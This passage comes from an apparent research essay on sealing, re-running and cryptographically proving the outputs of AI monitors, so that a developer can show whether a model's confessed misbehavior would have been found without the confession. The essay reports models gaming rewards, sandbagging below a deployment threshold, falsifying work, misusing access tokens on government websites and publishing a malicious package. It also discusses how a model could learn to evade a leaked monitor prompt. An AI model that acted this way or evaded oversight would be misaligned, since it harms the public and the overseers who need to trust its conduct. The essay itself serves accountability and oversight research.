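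Mismatches were fairly rare. In the hardest of eight workloads, 4,096 requests caused 3,351 rollbacks, and the system recomputed about 11% of the tokens. In most of the others, it recomputed less than 3%. When one request in 11 needed a repeatable answer, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 without guaranteeing repeatability and 415 in SGLang's deterministic mode. A developer could use LLM-42 to get repeatable answers from its monitor on the same servers that handle its ordinary traffic.

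Both methods guarantee identical results only on the same type of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents ReproFuse, a system that gives identical results across different types by building every calculation from one standardized operation that all the GPUs perform the same way. This would help if a dispute arose years later, when the original GPUs might be hard to find.

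A developer has to turn on one of these methods before it seals anything. If its monitor scored a transcript in March in the ordinary way, in a batch whose size nobody recorded, deterministic re-runs in December would all give the same score, but that score might not match the one from March. For monitors that read transcripts after the fact, when nobody is waiting for an answer, a slowdown of a third seems acceptable in exchange for a record that others can reproduce exactly.

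### Checking an answer without exact repetition

Even if the developer didn't plan for exact repetition, an outsider can check whether a sealed answer is close enough to what the frozen monitor would have written. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this, developed so that customers could check that a company selling access to a model runs that model and not a cheaper version.

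A model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, which is higher for more likely tokens. Many systems choose a token by adding random noise to each logit and picking the one with the highest total. Anyone who knows the random seed can recreate the noise exactly, so any remaining differences between runs come from the logits.

The checker doesn't generate a new answer. It feeds the original transcript and the finished answer through its own trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which is several times faster than writing the answer again. At each position, it computes

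gap = (ℓ_v + T·g_v) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c)

where v is the token the checker would have chosen, c is the token in the answer, ℓ is a token's logit, g its noise and T the temperature. If the two tokens are the same, the gap is zero. Suppose a monitor's sealed verdict is "clear", and the checker's totals are 7.31 for "flag" and 7.29 for "clear". The gap of 0.02 could easily be rounding. If the total for "clear" were 4.10, the gap would be 3.21, which would be hard to explain that way.

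Checking the sealed output token by token suits monitors that reason at length. The checker recomputes each token from the sealed text before it, so one mismatch can't throw off the rest of the comparison. When the provider ran the model honestly, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

Karvonen and colleagues told honest differences from dishonest ones by averaging the gaps over many tokens and comparing the average with those from honest runs on several hardware setups. The method distinguished models with weights compressed to 4 bits from the originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It needed roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, in which only the model's working memory was compressed. If a company substituted a completely different model, that should normally be easier to detect than either kind of compression, because the tokens would disagree far more often.

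The results were less clear when honest runs varied a lot. For one mixture-of-experts model, the basic method could not reliably detect a small increase in temperature if the honest runs came from two types of GPU, but it could when the checker used the same setup as the provider. One honest setup, which used different software, produced gaps about as large as those from compressing the working memory. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main comparison and noted that users must decide which differences to accept. For a sealed monitor, the developer and the outsider should make that decision before anyone knows which transcript matters.

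The method has several other limits:

- The checker needs the model's weights and, above temperature zero, the seed.
- An average over thousands of tokens tests a whole batch of answers. If a developer changed the verdict on one transcript out of 10,000, the average would barely move, so the checker should also look at the gap for the disputed verdict itself.
- Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for a larger one.
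- A match shows that the monitor could have produced the answer, but not when the developer wrote the monitor's prompt.

A developer that can choose the seed also has a new way to cheat. If a monitor flags a transcript in 30% of runs, the developer can soon find a seed that produces a flag, and every later check with that seed will reproduce it. The developer should therefore seal a rule for setting the seed, such as calculating it from the transcript's hash.

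Karvonen and colleagues also tested a more sensitive version that compares activations. The provider saves a compressed fingerprint of the model's activations as it runs, and the checker computes the same fingerprint later. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression. On matching hardware, the fingerprints needed less than half a byte per token, so a developer could seal them with each verdict with little extra storage. The fingerprints show that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it, because a developer could invent an answer and then run the model over it to get valid fingerprints.

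### Proving a run without sharing the weights

Everything described so far requires someone outside the company to have the monitor's weights, but a cryptographic proof of inference does not. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves that a particular model produced a particular reply.

The company first commits to the model's weights. For each reply, it describes the model's calculation as a very large system of equations and commits to all the intermediate values. A hash of those commitments determines random checks on the equations, so the company can't know the checks before it commits. If any step were false, the checks would almost certainly fail. The person checking the proof needs only the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof, and learns nothing about the weights.

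Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the costs:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once per roughly 16 million requests |
| Speed of proving | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU |
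| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking the proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary use | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

The prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). That is far too short for most transcripts of an AI agent's work. In the main test, the proof covered only one token of each reply, which would be enough for a monitor that answers with a single "yes" or "no". Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that Anthropic also tried checking every token of a reply and measured no difference in speed.

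A more basic difficulty is that the proof covers a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because these equations cannot easily describe rounding. Anthropic compared this version with 192 replies that the model had written in the ordinary way, and none matched the whole-number version's preferred token at every position. Song (2026) argues in *FlashProve-Next* that this is a serious flaw, since an honest company may be unable to prove a reply it really generated. A developer could avoid the problem by using the whole-number version as its monitor from the start and setting the threshold on that version's scores.

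*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that handles longer texts. It proved a 4,096-token run of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. It can prove runs of up to 16,384 tokens, including random choices made with a fixed seed. At that price, proofs for 10,000 transcripts of 4,096 tokens would cost about $640, but the developer only needs them for the disputed transcript and a few others. Solberg ran two standard tests on two models, and the whole-number version of each model scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original on both tests. The proofs gradually reveal the model's weights, so Solberg recommends the system for open-weight models.

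Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the company commits to every intermediate value and a verifier then checks a few random paths through the network. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes. The method is designed to catch a company that uses a model with substantially different behavior, so it may miss a monitor retuned after a confession, which might differ from the original on only a handful of transcripts.

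Song notes that re-running a model is an effective check when the checker has the weights, the full text and the seed. A custodian with a complete copy of the monitor has all three, so a re-run is enough, and it takes about as much compute as running the monitor once. A proof is worth the extra work if the developer won't let anyone else run its monitor, even in a secure enclave. A proof could also help if many people want to check the result themselves, since they wouldn't need a GPU.

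### The re-run, step by step

Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe a commercial service built around re-runs. Each request specifies a hash of the software package, the type of GPU, the driver version, the settings for choosing tokens, and the seed. Nobody repeats the calculation unless someone challenges the result. If that happens, other operators run it again on the same type of GPU and compare the outputs byte by byte. A developer and a custodian could follow a similar procedure for a sealed monitor:

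1. **Check the hashes.** The custodian compares every file in the manifest, and the disputed transcript, with the sealed hashes. If any file differs, the re-run stops.
2. **Rebuild the environment.** The custodian installs the listed software and uses the same type and number of GPUs, the same precision and the same batch size. It records anything it has to replace.
3. **Replay control transcripts.** An outsider picks perhaps 200 transcripts at random from the sealed batch, adds some that scored close to the threshold, and has the monitor score them again.
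4. **Run the disputed transcript among others.** The outsider mixes it with other transcripts, so that the people running the monitor can't give it special treatment.
5. **Compare the scores.** The outsider applies a tolerance that the developer sealed before the confession.
6. **Publish the mismatches.** The report lists every control that fell outside the tolerance, every change to the environment and every failed attempt.

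The custodian has to run the controls before the disputed transcript. If the control scores don't match the original ones, the custodian can then correct the environment without knowing how each correction affects the disputed score. If the disputed transcript were run first, the custodian could keep adjusting drivers and batch sizes until the monitor produced the score somebody wanted.

The hash check is still needed even when the controls match. A developer could train a monitor on a few examples resembling the confessed misbehavior and leave its scores for ordinary transcripts almost unchanged. Two hundred random controls would then probably all match, and only the disputed transcript would score differently.

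### Setting the tolerance

A developer can measure in advance how much the monitor's scores ordinarily vary. It might score 1,000 transcripts in every environment it considers acceptable and find that 99% of the differences in score are no larger than 0.02. It would then seal the measurements and a tolerance of 0.02. About two of 200 controls should exceed that tolerance by chance. If ten did, the environment or the monitor would almost certainly be different, because the probability of at least ten doing so by chance is less than 1 in 10,000 if the misses are independent.

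For a probe, comparing the values before σ turns them into scores between 0 and 1 is better than comparing the scores. A shift of 0.1 in a value before σ moves a score of 0.80 by about 0.016 but a score of 0.98 by only about 0.002, so a single tolerance on the scores would be too strict in the middle of the range or too loose near the ends.

A monitor that writes out its reasoning needs a different comparison. If the developer sealed the full answer, the outsider can check it token by token with the DiFR method. Otherwise, the outsider has to run the monitor several times and report how often it raises a flag.

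### When the result is undecided

Even with a small tolerance, some scores are too close to the threshold to determine which side they belong on. Suppose the disputed transcript was not in the sealed batch, so its only score comes from the re-run. If the threshold is 0.80 and the tolerance is 0.02, scores between 0.78 and 0.82 are too close.

| Re-run score | What the original run would have given | Result |
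|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | Probably 0.69 to 0.73 | No flag |
| 0.79 | Probably 0.77 to 0.81 | Undecided |
| 0.81 | Probably 0.79 to 0.83 | Undecided |
| 0.93 | Probably 0.91 to 0.95 | Flag |

A score of 0.81 is above the threshold, but the same monitor might have given the transcript 0.79, which is below it, if the servers had been busier. Reporting the score as a flag would overstate the monitor's precision.

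In the earlier example, 150 of the 10,000 transcripts scored between 0.70 and 0.80. If they were evenly spread, about 30 would be within 0.02 of the threshold, so few disputes should end undecided. But a developer that could set the tolerance after the confession might choose 0.10. The undecided range would then run from 0.70 to 0.90, and the confessed transcript, which scored 0.71, would count as undecided instead of a clear miss.

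If, however, the developer sealed a score of 0.81 before the confession and the re-run gives 0.79, the two scores agree within the tolerance. The monitor raised a flag at the time, and the re-run gives no reason to doubt that record. The flag therefore stands, even though the monitor might not have raised it on a busier server.

For an undecided transcript, the outsider can look for records of the environment the scheduled scan would have used and run the monitor there. If no such records exist, the outsider can run it in every acceptable environment and report the share in which it flags the transcript. If it does so in 7 of 12 equally likely environments, the chance of discovery falls to about 29%, from the 50% calculated earlier for a monitor certain to flag the transcript.

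## What the cases share, where they differ, and the procedure they support

The claims a developer can make after a confession depend mostly on what it had fixed in advance. The two court cases, Anthropic's reviews and the four bodies of technical work differ a good deal in this respect.

| Case | What someone fixed, and when | Who could check it | What later knowledge could still change | Claim it supports, or would support for a monitor |
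|---|---|---|---|---|
| North's prosecution | Evidence filed with a court before he testified | The court, and the defense at a hearing | What witnesses remembered | Independent source, which failed because of the witnesses |
| *Nix v. Williams* | Search teams, grids and instructions, before Williams led police to the body | The courts, through testimony | The plan for the last county | Inevitable discovery |
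| Anthropic's reviews | Stored transcripts, but no search plan | METR, and the public for one transcript | The search, the choice of monitors and the reading of the transcripts | Neither, on the public record |
| Gao's probe audit | Probe and thresholds, before a single test run | Anyone with the saved scores | How the alarm treats a tied score | Independent source |
| Language-model monitors | Version and prompt, for as long as the vendor keeps the model | Anyone with access to the model | Which of several verdicts to report | Independent source, and inevitable discovery while the model still runs |
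| Luck and colleagues' repaired audit | The model, before the auditor draws test cases | The auditor, through a proof | Nothing about the committed model | Independent source |
| Re-runs | Software, hardware and settings, at the original run | A custodian, or anyone with a proof | The tolerance, if nobody sealed it | Mostly inevitable discovery |

In most of these cases, someone made a record early enough, but what it left out caused problems. Walsh's files did not contain everything his witnesses would say, and the Iowa grids stopped at a county line. A sealed verdict may be only one of several the monitor could have given. A developer can't foresee every gap, but it can keep the whole monitor and use it to answer later questions.

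### People, real searches and exact copies

A frozen monitor solves the problem McFarlane posed, because nothing it processes later can change it. But people still decide what to scan and what a flag means. Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of its automated flags on faulty training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The developer can't freeze reviewers' judgment, so it has to seal their conclusions as well.

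McFarlane knew he had heard North testify, but a confession can get into a monitor's training data without anyone noticing. Anthropic similarly discovered in the spring of 2026 that it had accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning in some runs, and traced the leak to several misconfigurations.

Another difference is whether anyone was searching. The volunteers in Iowa were on the road when Williams agreed to help, whereas a claim about a monitor often concerns a scan that nobody ran. Committing to a threshold before the evidence exists avoids some of the guesswork about what that scan would have found. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) studies probes meant to catch an AI agent as it gives in and leaks information. For one model, the researchers set the threshold before they collected the test episodes, so nobody could have tuned the probe to those episodes. A developer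 gets the same protection for every transcript its models produce after the seal, as long as the frozen monitor scores it before anyone asks for a confession.

The early commitment made that probe's record more trustworthy but did not make its alarms more reliable. The researchers set thresholds that allowed alarms on about 5% of an agent's harmless calls, so the probe still raised at least one alarm in a sizeable share of the episodes where the agent refused to leak.

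Exact repetition matters more for a claim of inevitable discovery than for one of independent source. An independent-source claim rests on a flag that the monitor raised before the confession, so a re-run that only approximately matches does it little harm. With inevitable discovery, the re-run may be the only evidence of what the monitor would have done.

### A proposed procedure

The procedure below is a proposal that combines precautions from all seven cases. The public record does not show any developer using all of it.

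Before inviting a confession, the developer should:

1. State in its promise to the model which consequences the promise covers, whether the developer may rely on inevitable discovery, and which public log and signing key it will use for its seals.
2. Seal the manifest of every monitor it might later cite, including the threshold, the tolerance for re-runs and the rule for combining repeated verdicts.
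3. Seal all the scores so far, including those below the threshold, along with any conclusions that reviewers have reached.
4. Seal the list of transcripts covered, the list of those still due for scanning, and the schedule for scans and reviews. The total number of transcripts should come from a system separate from the monitor.
5. Give a custodian a copy of each monitor, and have the custodian run it once to make sure that it works.

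After the confession, it should:

6. Store the confession securely, and log when it arrived and every person and automated job with access to it.
7. Finish the scheduled scans with the frozen copy, and have people who haven't read the confession review the flags in their usual order.
8. Let the custodian re-run the frozen copy, and only the frozen copy, on any disputed transcript.
9. Open every seal that covers the transcript, including those of monitors that missed it.
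10. Seal each later version of the working monitor under its own date, and mark its flags as coming after the confession.

A developer that can't do all of this should start with the third and fourth steps. Sealed scores remain useful even if nobody can run the monitor again, and nobody can reliably reconstruct a list of what was due for scanning once they know which transcript matters.

Gao's audit suggests one more precaution, a small program that works out the strongest claim the frozen evidence supports. The program cannot refit a probe or look for a better threshold, and it falls back to a weaker claim if the evidence for a stronger one is missing. Gao checked it with 20 invented cases, some with tied scores or too few examples. On the real data, none of the four tasks reached the highest level of claim, a valid alarm policy. A developer could seal a similar program, so that nobody has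 to decide after a confession how strong a claim the evidence supports.

### Four outcomes for one transcript

In the running example, the disputed transcript scored 0.71 and the threshold was 0.80. Changing a few details gives four different outcomes.

Suppose first that the sealed score had been 0.93. The monitor would then have flagged the transcript before the confession, so the developer would have an independent source for that flag. If a reviewer had also read the transcript and sealed a conclusion, little would remain in dispute. But if the flag was still waiting in a queue, the developer would have to argue inevitable discovery for the review, using its sealed review rule to show that someone would have read the transcript.

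Now suppose the transcript was on the list for Friday's scan instead of in the sealed batch, and the model confesses on Wednesday. On Friday the frozen copy scores the transcript 0.93. If reviewers who know nothing of the confession then find the misbehavior, the developer can claim an independent source, by the reasoning in *Murray*. If the developer had to act on Thursday and that review never happened, it can claim only inevitable discovery. The sealed list and a rule that reviewers read every flag raise the chance of discovery from the 50% worked out earlier to about 70%, which meets the preponderance standard but might not satisfy Justice Brennan's.

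The transcript originally scored 0.71, and the frozen copy of the monitor gives it 0.71 again. A monitor retuned after the confession gives it 0.93. This new flag supports neither claim, because it shows only that the retuned monitor can detect something its engineers already knew about. The developer should report that its monitor missed the misbehavior, unless another sealed plan, such as a rule to read the 250 highest-scoring transcripts, would have led someone to the transcript.

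Moving the threshold slightly could also produce such a flag. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification, one kind of deceptive behavior, on the recorded work of agents running on Google's Gemini. The probe caught 18.9% of the runs that contained falsification when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, and 56.8% when it allowed them on 2%.

The last possibility is a score too close to the threshold to decide. Suppose again that the transcript was due for scanning on Friday, but the frozen copy gives it 0.79, within the sealed tolerance of 0.02. The developer should report the result as undecided. If the custodian finds that the monitor flags the transcript in 7 of 12 equally likely environments, the chance of discovery is

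7/12 × 0.7 ≈ 0.41,

which fails the preponderance test even with a sealed schedule and review rule. The monitor would have to flag it in at least nine of the 12 environments to bring the chance above one half. If the custodian can't test the environments, the doubt should count against the developer, which chose the threshold and made the promise.

### A frozen copy beside the live monitor

The main objection to freezing a monitor is that the developer should use confessions to improve it. If a model admits to a kind of misbehavior that the monitor missed, leaving the monitor unchanged would put people at risk to keep the evidence clean.

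There is good evidence that such information helps. Barak and colleagues gave a monitor the model's confession, either alongside the model's written reasoning or in place of it. Detection improved on some tests, although in many cases the confession was less useful than the reasoning. Anthropic learned even more from its July incidents, which led it to simulate a kind of hacking exercise it had never tested, one that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about a third of runs, and always stated that the environment was fake when they did.

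The developer can meet the objection by keeping a frozen copy as evidence while it updates the live monitor as often as it likes. Stopping changes to a working system is expensive. In April 2026 Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software around them. It flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments during that time, so the pause was probably worthwhile, but few companies would do the same after every confession. Keeping a frozen copy lets engineers start updating the live monitor the same afternoon, while the copy finishes the scans already due and remains available for disputes.

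Anthropic already does part of this. After the incidents, it began running an additional offline classifier on its internal use of Claude, instructed to look for similar behavior, while it worked on making its existing offline monitor harder to mislead. Adding a separate monitor makes the old one easier to preserve than rewriting it would, as long as someone copies the old one before its next update.

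The live monitor can also do things that the frozen copy should not. If a model confesses to a new way of escaping its test environment, the developer will want the live monitor to block the next attempt at once. The developer could say in its promise that blocking such attempts does not count as using the confession against the model.

A frozen copy becomes less useful as models and their tasks change, so the developer should eventually freeze a newer version.

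### When the updated monitor finds something else

Keeping two monitors does not settle what to do if the updated one flags different misconduct by the model that confessed. Anthropic's continuing review shows how this could arise. In October 2026, the company disclosed further cases in which Claude had misused outside systems, including government websites. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, quotes a White House statement that the company discovered these cases in late September.

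Some of these cases involved Mythos 5, the model that published a malicious software package in an earlier incident. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, the model was supposed to identify the location in a photo. It found access tokens for a government property map and used them to query the map's server directly. In another task, it requested a token from a state agency's website to get data without paying the fee.

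Suppose Mythos 5 had confessed to publishing the package, and that confession, rather than OpenAI's disclosure, had prompted the search. Under the rule in *Kastigar*, which forbids using testimony as a lead, Anthropic could not have used the tokens against the model. Anthropic could have used them if its promise had followed the 1990 oil-spill law, which protects only the report itself.

Both kinds of promise have a weakness. Under the broad one, a model could confess to something small to protect itself from whatever the improved monitor finds later. Under the narrow one, a confession gives the developer reason to look harder at everything else the model has done, so a model with a lot to hide has a strong incentive to say nothing.

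The frozen copy can settle some of these disputes. If it also flags the other transcript, and that transcript was on the sealed schedule, the developer can make its usual claim and ignore the updated monitor. Cases that only the updated monitor flags are harder. One compromise would let the developer use such flags to repair or contain the model but not to penalize it. This is hard to apply to retraining, which repairs the model but may also be the consequence the model would act most strongly to avoid.

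It may not be clear what counts as different misconduct. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model learns that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50%, which gives it a reason to fail on purpose. Barak and colleagues found that confession training seemed to make confessions worse on this test. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but did not say explicitly that it was trying to stay below 50%. If a monitor later reveals that motive, the developer could call it either new misconduct or a detail of the misconduct already confessed.

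A promise could avoid some of these arguments by covering exactly what is in the transcript where the confessed act took place. That could still be a lot, since the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The developer should choose the boundary before the confession, because afterwards it will know which one favors it.

### Cost, secrecy and leaks

Sealing a batch of scores takes almost no resources, and saving activations slows a model very little. On the 7-billion-parameter model in Gao's agent tests, the delay was too small to measure when the model processed one text at a time, and 0.067% when it processed eight. Storage and repeated runs take more resources. If the frozen and live monitors are about the same size, running both on all new traffic doubles the computation needed for monitoring. Running the frozen copy on a random tenth of the traffic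 adds only 10%, but then any given transcript has only a one-in-ten chance of being scored by the frozen copy before a confession. Staff time may well be the largest cost, because the procedure needs people to keep the lists and logs, and reviewers who avoid seeing confessions.

A commitment hides a monitor's prompt and threshold, but the custodian still needs a working copy. For a probe, this could mean handing over the monitored model as well. In *AgentDecept*, the researchers replayed the Gemini agents' transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and the probes read that model's activations instead of Gemini's. A developer that did this with an open-weight model could give a custodian the complete monitor without giving up the weights of the monitored model. The low detection rate at the 1% setting suggests that the developer would also need a stronger monitor.

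A leak into training data is more worrying, because a model trained on the sealed prompt could learn what the monitor looks for. Anthropic accidentally trained on written reasoning despite working hard to avoid it, so a monitor's prompt could plausibly end up in training too. In February 2026 Anthropic undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. Among other things, the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a habit it had picked up from training tasks that did mention one. A detailed description of what a reviewer looks for might affect a model's behavior more than those mentions did.

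Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the sealed files off the systems that assemble training data. They can also put a unique string in the file that holds the prompt and search the training data for that string. The string should stay outside the text that the monitor receives, since even small changes in wording can alter the monitor's verdicts.

If the prompt leaks anyway, the frozen copy's scores are still good evidence about transcripts that models produced before the leak. Models trained afterwards may have trained on the prompt, so a low score means much less for them, and the developer should stop relying on that copy to monitor them. The same applies if the developer has to publish the prompt to settle a dispute.

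### A lighter version

The full procedure makes sense when a lot depends on the outcome, for example if the developer might withdraw the model or wants to tell the public that its monitoring works. Many confessions are about much smaller things, such as a missed word count. If the developer promises that a confession will have no consequences, as OpenAI does for rewards during training, it doesn't need to prove where else it got the information.

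For consequences that are minor and easy to reverse, such as taking a model off one internal tool for a week, a nightly seal should be enough. The developer would hash that day's scores, transcript list and manifest together with a random value, and get the hash timestamped. It would run the monitor once per transcript and keep the files itself instead of using a custodian. It would not need a measured tolerance or special software for exact repetition, and it could use a rented model.

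In return, the developer could claim only that the sealed record had already flagged the transcript. If the monitor had missed the transcript, the developer would have to count that as a miss and could not use a later re-run to argue that it would have found the misbehavior anyway.

The promise should list which consequences require the full procedure, so that the developer can't switch to the lighter one when a re-run might embarrass it. An outsider could also pick a night at random every few months and ask the developer to open that night's seal, to check that the files still exist and that the manifest describes the monitor in use at the time.
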